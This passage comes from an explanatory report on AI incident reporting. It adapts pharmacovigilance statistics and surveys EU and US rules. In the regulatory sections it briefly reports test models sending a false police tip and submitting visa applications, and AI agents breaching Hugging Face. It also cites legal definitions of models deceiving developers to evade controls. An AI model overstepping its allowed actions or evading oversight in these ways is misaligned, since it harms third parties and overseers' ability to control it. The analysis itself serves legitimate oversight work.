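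The narrow time window made this possible. At the baseline rate CDC used, 56,253 infants would have about 0.4 cases in any five days, and the vaccine added five to 11. Over a whole year, the same extra cases would be mixed with about 29 ordinary ones. Detecting one extra case per 10,000 infants in a full year's data would take about 880,000 infants in each group, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

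CDC notes that harms are harder to evaluate when they have a delayed onset or occur in smaller populations. A slowly growing dependence on a chatbot would therefore be harder to evaluate than the vaccine case or a tenfold overdose that makes someone ill the same day.

### Comparing shares of reports

CDC knew roughly how many doses infants had received. Analysts who have only reports can use disproportionality analysis, which checks whether a harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. Suppose a national office collects reports about AI models and wants to know whether model X gives wrong medication doses unusually often. The counts here are invented.

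| | Reports of wrong doses | Reports of other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other models | c = 90 | d = 8,910 | 9,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the harm's share of reports about model X by its share of reports about all other models:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

Wrong doses make up 3 per cent of the reports about model X and 1 per cent of the reports about other models, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 3. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common rule for when to look further, which requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts are from those expected if the shares were equal, and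 here it is 28.7. Model X meets all three criteria, so the result is a "signal of disproportionate reporting".

Model X can have a PRR of 3 for wrong doses and still give them less often than other models do. Suppose people used model X a billion times and all other models together another billion times, and reported the same proportion of harms for each. With 30 reports of wrong doses against the others' 90, model X would give wrong doses at a third of their rate. Its PRR is high only because users report so few other problems with it.

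The ratio can also miss a dangerous model. If model X caused every kind of harm ten times as often as its rivals, each harm would make up the same share of its reports as of theirs, and the PRR would be 1. A fault common to most models would also be hard to detect, because it would raise the share in both rows. This matters for language models, which often make the same mistakes even when different companies built them.

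### Publicity, duplicates and unrelated complaints

Small changes in who reports what can create a signal or remove one. The table alters only the reports about model X.

| Situation | Wrong-dose reports | All reports about model X | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| Model X is like the others | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Model X is like the others, but news coverage triples its wrong-dose reports | 30 | 1,020 | 2.9 |
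| Original example, but 18 of the 30 reports are duplicates that staff remove | 12 | 982 | 1.2 |
| Original example, plus 2,000 complaints about a billing error | 30 | 3,000 | 1.0 |

News coverage can produce almost the same rise in reports as a real fault. Reports of intussusception after RotaShield rose from 15 in early July 1999 to 112 by the end of the year, even though the vaccine was suspended in mid-July. Publicity probably prompted doctors to report earlier cases. Cutroneo and colleagues suggest checking how the ratio changes over time, since a signal that appears only after a news story deserves less trust. The later RotaShield reports, however, concerned a real harm.

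Duplicates are common in drug safety data. For *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, researchers downloaded 21.6 million records from the US drug-report database and removed 3.4 million (16 per cent) as duplicates, keeping the latest version of each numbered case. This method cannot detect duplicates when a patient and a doctor report the same event under different case numbers.

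Many unrelated complaints can hide a signal by enlarging the denominator, an effect called masking. Some complaints about medical devices are far more common than others. openFDA, the US regulator's public data service, listed 162,212 recent device reports under "Failure to Osseointegrate" (an implant did not bond with the bone) and 10,231 under "Computer Software Problem". Analysts can rerun the comparison without the dominant complaint or within one type of product. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, analyses vaccines separately because some reactions are over-represented in vaccine reports.

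### What follows a signal

Someone has to read the reports behind a signal and then look for better data, but this often does not happen. In *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) looked for later studies of 56 suspected new reactions to 24 drugs, which researchers had published after disproportionality analyses. They found none that confirmed a reaction, and one, on antivirals in pregnancy, found no link. The other reactions may still be real. But anyone can quickly run hundreds of comparisons on a public database, so some false alarms are certain.

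The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains that raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays or prevents the discovery of real reactions. It also cites evidence that higher ratios tend to go with higher true risks. Loke and colleagues point out that this evidence came from 15 drug reactions chosen because they were already well established. A comparison of 125 adverse effects of randomly selected drugs found only a weak correlation between the ratios and the risks measured in systematic reviews. The size of a ratio therefore seems a poor guide to how dangerous a newly suspected harm is.

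For an AI model, the next step would be to find deployers that keep usage logs. If model X gives a wrong dose once in 100,000 answers, a group of hospitals with three million dosing answers in their combined logs should have about 30 wrong doses. Investigators could check these and calculate a rate, which they could not do from the reports alone.

Reports are much weaker evidence for outcomes that are already common. Few doctors suspect a drug when a patient has a heart attack, so Cutroneo and colleagues recommend using health-care records to study heart disease and cancer. Reports are weak evidence of the scan tool's extra missed cancers for the same reason.

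### How many reactions go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with reactions found by intensive monitoring. In the median study, 94 per cent of reactions went unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent, so a hundred reports could represent about 560 reactions or as many as 5,000.

Even serious reactions often go unreported. In studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median under-reporting rate was still 85 per cent. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, of which only 4 per cent reached the national reporting programme. By contrast, CDC estimates that about half of the intussusception cases after RotaShield were reported, as the vaccine's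 label had asked doctors to do.

No single correction factor can turn the number of reports into the total number of harms. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared British reports with hospital admissions for 20 types of drug reaction. The number of reports ranged from zero to 130 per cent of the number of admissions, depending on the reaction.

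Under-reporting would not distort the PRR if people reported the same proportion of every harm for every product. But if users of model X are twice as likely as other users to report a wrong dose, perhaps because its app has a reporting button beside each medical answer, the ratio roughly doubles. A provider can therefore look worse than others because it makes reporting easier.

### Medicines for rare diseases

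A medicine for a rare disease may have so few users that even complete reporting would yield little data. Cutroneo and colleagues note that regulators may monitor such medicines more closely after approval, especially those approved quickly on preliminary evidence. Comparing the medicine only with others for similar patients reduces noise but can miss real reactions. One stronger option is a registry that follows every patient, whether or not a doctor suspects a problem.

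Suppose 2,000 people take such a medicine and doctors report 6 per cent of reactions. A reaction that affects one patient in 100 would harm 20 people and produce 1.2 reports on average. The chance of at least three reports, the usual minimum for a signal, is 12 per cent. A registry would record all 20 cases, and doctors could compare them with what usually happens to people with the disease.

Even a perfect registry has only a 33 per cent chance of recording at least one case of a reaction that affects one patient in 5,000. Following every patient in the registry overcomes under-reporting, but the reaction may not occur in any of them.

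Tigrinya speakers who call a hospital phone line are in a similar position to these patients. A registry of their calls would quickly reveal a failure rate of one in four, but not a fault that affects one call in 5,000. The small clinics in the dosing example are better placed because they all use the same model. If they sent their reports to the same office, the reports could accumulate like those for a widely used drug.

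### Reports about AI-enabled medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already collects reports about medical devices, including those that use AI. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports to 823 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared from 2010 to 2023.

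Two product types, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and an app-based blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63 per cent. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices produced more than 98 per cent of all reports. That looks too high, since the four most-reported product types in their own table account for 82 per cent, but the reports are extremely concentrated either way.

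Nobody knows how often people used each device, and some manufacturers may report more diligently, so these products are not necessarily the most dangerous. Many of the reports about the glucose monitor described user mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. A remote heart monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

Many reports lacked basic facts, and AI-enabled devices fared worse than devices in general.

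| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(The paper gives 73 per cent for the second AI figure, but its counts, 610 of 943, work out to 65 per cent.) Even completed fields could mislead, since both reports classified as deaths concerned patients whose families had not linked the death to the device.

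Some failures do not fit the reporting form. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80 per cent chance of having a disease when only 30 have it. The device badly overestimates the risk, but no single patient's result proves this, since a patient with an 80 per cent chance of having the disease may still be well. Each form covers one event, classified as a malfunction, an injury or a death. It has no place to record that a tool has become less accurate as the patients changed, or that it works worse for one ethnic group.

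In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Ren, Zheng and colleagues compared reports with recalls for 903 devices. They searched the FDA's reports and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing for 826 devices. Yet those 826 included 22 of the 43 devices that were recalled, about half. Reports were still somewhat informative, since 27 per cent of the devices with a report or notice were recalled, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. Part of that gap may arise because a safety notice can announce the same problem that led to the recall.

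The number of reports has grown. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation, counts at least 1,401 reports about AI devices from 2021 to October 2025. One device in the investigation, a navigation system for sinus surgery called TruDi, had been on the market for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021. According to OODA Loop's *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi before that change and has received at least 100 since.

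The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the AI made surgery more dangerous. Surgeons may have used the system far more often, and lawsuits may have prompted reports. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*). The number of operations before and after the change and a review of the individual cases would help to settle the question.

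### Where AI differs from drugs

An AI product's model may change from one year to the next, whereas a tablet's active ingredient normally stays the same. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9 per cent of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software-version updates. Suppose wrong doses normally make up 1 per cent of reports about model X, as they do for its rivals. Of model X's 1,000 reports, 100 concern a new version, and 3 per cent of those involve wrong doses. Across all versions the PRR is only 1.2. For the new version alone it is 3, but that rests on three reports, and the chi-squared statistic is 2.2, too low for a signal. By the time enough reports arrive, the provider may have replaced the version.

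A drug also has approved uses and doses, whereas people use a chatbot for almost anything. If clinics prefer model X, it will receive more reports of wrong doses than a model used mostly for programming, even if both answer medical questions equally well. Drug analysts face a similar problem when a medicine is given to higher-risk patients, but they can compare that medicine with others for the same condition. An AI reporting office could compare models within one task, but only if the reports recorded the task.

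Reports of drug reactions usually add to evidence from trials, which should already have revealed the common ones. Many AI medical devices lack that evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three cleared devices with studies of outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. Reports about the others may have to reveal common harms as well as rare ones.

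Finally, patients generally know which medicines they have taken, and a doctor can check the prescription. But patients harmed by an AI scribe's omission may not know that AI was involved. If they do not mention the scribe when they report the harm, no later analysis of reports about AI can count their report.

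## Rules and proposals for reporting across organisations

A clinic that catches a tenfold overdose can warn other clinics using the same model only by telling someone who will pass the warning on. The European Union and a few US states have passed laws on who must report AI incidents, and to whom. These laws mainly cover serious harm and the largest AI developers, and some of the main duties have not taken effect yet.

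### The EU's rules

Article 73 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers "high-risk" systems. These include tools that screen job applicants, grade students or assess borrowers, and AI in many medical devices. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happen. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text, in which an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

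- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider has 15 days to report, or 10 if someone has died. It has two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or involves a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. It can send an incomplete report first, and must then investigate and correct the problem. Under Article 26, as adopted in 2024, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities.

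The deadlines run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so they never start for a harm that nobody notices. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an AI model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 while Anthropic was testing it. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. A 15-day limit would have done little to shorten that delay, because most of it came before Anthropic detected the tip.

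Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026 but has no practical effect yet, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not start until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone tools and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The National Law Review notes that the rules for stand-alone tools, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Tools already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

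For medical devices, Article 73 will cover only breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's older device regulation already covers deaths and injuries. Unlike Article 73, that regulation, as adopted in 2017, also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents or expected side effects if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. This rule can apply to a small effect, but someone still needs enough cases to show that the rise is significant.

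Article 72 is the part of the AI Act that comes closest to pooling data across organisations. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform, including data that deployers may supply. For example, the maker of a tool that reads medical scans could combine diagnoses from every hospital that uses it. But Article 72 does not require hospitals to collect those diagnoses, and each provider only has to analyse data on its own products.

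Article 55 of the Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, places a separate duty on providers of the largest general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The duty has applied since August 2025, but providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply.

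### US state laws and federal guidance

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". According to Sidhu and colleagues, the term covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
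- a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The developer must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also limits the term to a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

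New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both laws use essentially the same definition as California's but shorten the deadline to 72 hours, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

No federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists narrower duties that may apply. For example, listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

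In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that companies must report incidents like one Anthropic had disclosed to the State Department, in which a model in testing submitted 20 visa applications through a public government website. The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

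At its first formal meeting on 15 October, the Super Intelligence Force gave a defence official the job of building a reporting system but discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The declaration therefore looks more like a warning than a legal duty.

The next day, three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents, without instruction, take significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks, so it has little bearing on a clinic that drafts medication instructions.

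### What would be reported

The table applies these rules to the harms used as examples so far, assuming that all the EU's duties are in force.

| Harm | EU AI Act | US state laws and federal guidance | Must anyone combine the cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rare event:** a model's tenfold overdose seriously injures a patient | The model's provider reports it, if the model is among the largest and the provider learns of the injury | Not covered | The AI Office receives the reports, but Article 55 does not require it to calculate a rate |
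| **Rare event:** a nurse catches the same overdose in time | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| **Small effect:** a scan tool raises missed cancers from 50 to 55 per 1,000 | Probably no report of any single case | Not covered | The tool's provider must analyse the performance data it collects |
| **Small group:** a credit tool refuses sound borrowers from a small minority | The tool's provider reports a breach of fundamental rights, if someone finds evidence of it | Not covered | The tool's provider must analyse the performance data it collects |
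| **Small group:** a hospital's appointment line fails one in four Tigrinya calls | Probably not covered, because the line is unlikely to be high-risk | Not covered | No |

Article 73 requires at least a "reasonable likelihood" that the AI system caused the incident. For the scan tool, five of every 55 missed cancers are extra, so the chance that the tool caused any one of them is about 9 per cent. A provider could reasonably decide that this chance is too low to require a report. The council whose system refused all 34 applicants from one minority would also lack statistically significant evidence of discrimination.

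National authorities must pass every report of a serious incident to the European Commission. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should help authorities identify harmful patterns. But Article 73 does not require providers to report exposure, so the authorities could not calculate incident rates.

Thresholds based on computing power leave out harms from smaller models. California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but a model trained with a tenth of that could recommend wrong drug doses just as often. The state laws also place their duties on developers, so a clinic, school or council that only uses AI does not have to report anything under them.

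The EU's high-risk rules depend on what a system is for, so they cover small providers too. But they may leave a gap for organisations that build their own tools. Read literally, Article 73 applies to systems "placed on the Union market", and a tool that a hospital builds from a free model for its own use never reaches the market.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach made headlines around the world, but California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

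OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach, since nobody died or was injured and the breach arguably caused none of the other harms in the EU's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

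The notification was still useful because it gave the AI Office an account it could question. However, GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. OpenAI chose to publish its own report and allow an outside investigation. GovAI considers that investigation useful but says its limited scope left important questions open.

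The breach would probably have counted as a control incident under the federal guidance of October 2026. That definition is based on what the agents did, whereas most of California's depends on death, injury or catastrophe. A definition based on behaviour can identify a dangerous fault before anyone is hurt, but it is little help with a wrong dose or a missed cancer, where the system does its assigned task badly.

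### Near misses and investigations

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely track near misses, but no comparable system is widely used for AI.

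Reporting near misses could make rare harms much easier to detect. Suppose 12 of the 200 wrong doses that the 5,000 clinics produce each year cause serious injury, and staff catch the other 188 in time. If clinics report 6 per cent of the injuries, the median rate in studies of doctors reporting drug reactions, the reporting office can expect 0.7 reports a year. It has a 4 per cent chance of receiving at least three, the usual minimum for a signal in drug safety. If the clinics also report 2 per cent of the near misses, the expected number rises to 4.5 and the chance of at least three rises to 82 per cent.

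Near-miss reports would not show the scan tool's effect, because if a second doctor finds a cancer that the first one missed, nobody can tell whether the first doctor would have found it without the tool.

GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, rules requiring developers to preserve specified data, and checks that developers make the fixes they promise. An investigator with the provider's records might find that the dosing fault occurs only with certain combinations of medicines. Clinics could then check those combinations without waiting for more cases.

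Such an investigation depends on records that public reports leave out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that developers and deployers keep logs of an agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. The paper separates what belongs in the incident report from what an organisation should keep and show investigators on request. A small clinic could then file a short report and leave the technical detail to the provider. Someone would still have to make sure the logs were kept, because records can be lost, as one site's data were in the FAMOS hospital trial.

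### Reporting along the supply chain

A provider can report only the incidents it hears about, and with an open-weight model it may hear of none. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reporting should therefore cover the whole supply chain, from the model's developer to the organisations that deploy it. It also argues that the rules should take into account how independently a system acts, where it is used and what tools it can operate, instead of relying on the computing power used in training.

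Deployers would need to name the model and version in their reports. A hospital that bought the model inside another product may not know these details, so the company that built the product would have to supply them.

More than 400 people discussed how to manage AI incidents at a workshop in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says future work should clarify what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for.

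Large developers have begun to share some information with each other. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so it would probably not cover a dosing fault. It is unclear how the companies use the agreement.

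### A common format

Reports from different countries are hard to combine if they record different things. Sidhu and colleagues compare the Commission's draft template with frameworks from the OECD and from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission's template identifies the product and its software version. The OECD's collects more about how people were using the system and which groups it harmed, such as children. CSET's includes more technical documentation and records how frequent the harm is.

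The European Commission says it wants its approach to align with the OECD's. An ideal form for detecting shared faults would record the product version, as the Commission's does, and the context, as the OECD's does. Sidhu and colleagues do not include exposure among the main elements they compare, but an office could collect it separately as a monthly number of uses from each deployer or provider.

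### One incident or many

A common format also needs a rule on whether one fault that gives 200 patients a wrong dose counts as one incident or 200. Article 73 allows for an incident that occurs in more than one country but doesn't settle whether separate injuries from one fault count as one incident.

Neither answer is a reliable measure of safety. Suppose the provider halves the error rate over a year while the number of dosing answers triples.

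| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing answers | 20 million | 60 million |
| Incidents, if each wrong dose counts | 200 | 300 |
| Incidents, if each fault counts | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong doses per 100,000 answers | 1 | 0.5 |

Counting each wrong dose makes the model appear to have become more dangerous, but the number of faults has not changed, and would not change even if the number of wrong doses rose to 3,000.

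The choice can also determine whether a harm is reportable. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. If 120 of the 200 patients were seriously injured, a single incident covering all of them would exceed that threshold, while each of 200 separate incidents would fall far below it. A harm spread across many small deployers could therefore stay below the threshold even if it injured as many people as a disaster at one large hospital.

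Merging cases can also erase a statistical signal. In the earlier example of model X, 30 reports of wrong doses gave a proportional reporting ratio of 3. If the office merged those 30 reports into one because they shared a cause, but did not merge reports about other models, the ratio would fall to 0.1.

The simplest solution is to record each harmful event separately and link it to a fault once investigators identify one. The office can then count people harmed, deployers affected or distinct faults, depending on the question. The AI Incident Database already does something similar by listing repeat cases as "variants" of a known incident. Deciding which events share a fault is difficult, since 200 wrong doses might come from one flaw in the model or from several flaws that look alike.

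### Liability, secrecy and competition

Companies may fear that an honest report will be used against them. Hoefer points out that a report showing what failed and when engineers knew about it is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent a repeat. A small clinic may worry even more, because one lawsuit could close it.

The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. GovAI proposes pilot schemes that give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. In November 2026, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents over the next 12 months. But this advice would not stop an injured patient from suing.

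US aviation offers a stronger model. Pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes names before sharing the reports. A similar reporting system for AI could protect the report itself while still letting patients sue using their medical records. Hiding the facts from injured people as well would be hard to justify, since they may have no other way to learn that AI was involved.

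Trade secrets are a weaker objection to basic reporting. Finding a pattern requires the model's version, the task, the harm and the date, none of which reveals how the model works. An investigation may need logs and internal documents, but the AI Act already requires authorities to keep them confidential.

Competition law could be a problem if rival companies exchange information directly. A US law from 2015 gives them some antitrust protection when they share information about cyber threats, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reported in November that the law was close to expiring. Its protection also would not cover faults that are not cyber threats, such as a tendency to misstate doses. Companies could avoid most of the difficulty by sending reports to a public office, because they would not need to talk to one another and the reports need not mention prices or future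 products.

### Privacy, cost and trivial reports

Reports about small groups are the hardest to make anonymous, for the same reason that Clio discards small clusters. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from data that an organisation has tried to anonymise. Removing details such as a patient's language or illness would protect the patient but could hide the pattern of harm. An office could keep those details private and publish only combined results, though patients would have to trust it with their data.

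The time needed to write reports seems manageable. If each of the 200 wrong doses took three hours to report, the 5,000 clinics would spend 600 hours a year between them, or about seven minutes each. Finding the errors takes much longer, since a nurse who spent a minute checking each of a clinic's 4,000 instructions would need about 67 hours a year. Clinics have good reason to check doses anyway, but a reporting rule doesn't help those that lack the staff to do it.

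Matias and Zhang propose infrastructure that makes reporting easier. For example, a button in the clinic's software could fill in the model, version and date.

A broad duty to report could also overwhelm the office that receives the reports. Suppose 1 in 50 of the clinics' 20 million medication instructions has a trivial fault, such as odd wording. Reporting them all would produce 400,000 reports a year, or 2,000 for each wrong dose. Sidhu and colleagues warn about this burden, especially if people have to review the reports by hand. But they also note that harms that look insignificant one at a time can be severe in total, which is the argument for collecting minor cases.

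*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries to consider how mandatory thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels. AI deployers could report serious injuries at once, send near misses through a simple voluntary form, and submit everything else as monthly totals of uses and errors. The 5,000 clinics would send 60,000 short monthly entries a year, which a computer could check for unusual rises. If the totals included outcomes such as missed cancers, they could reveal a small effect. Rules based on individual incidents are unlikely to do so.
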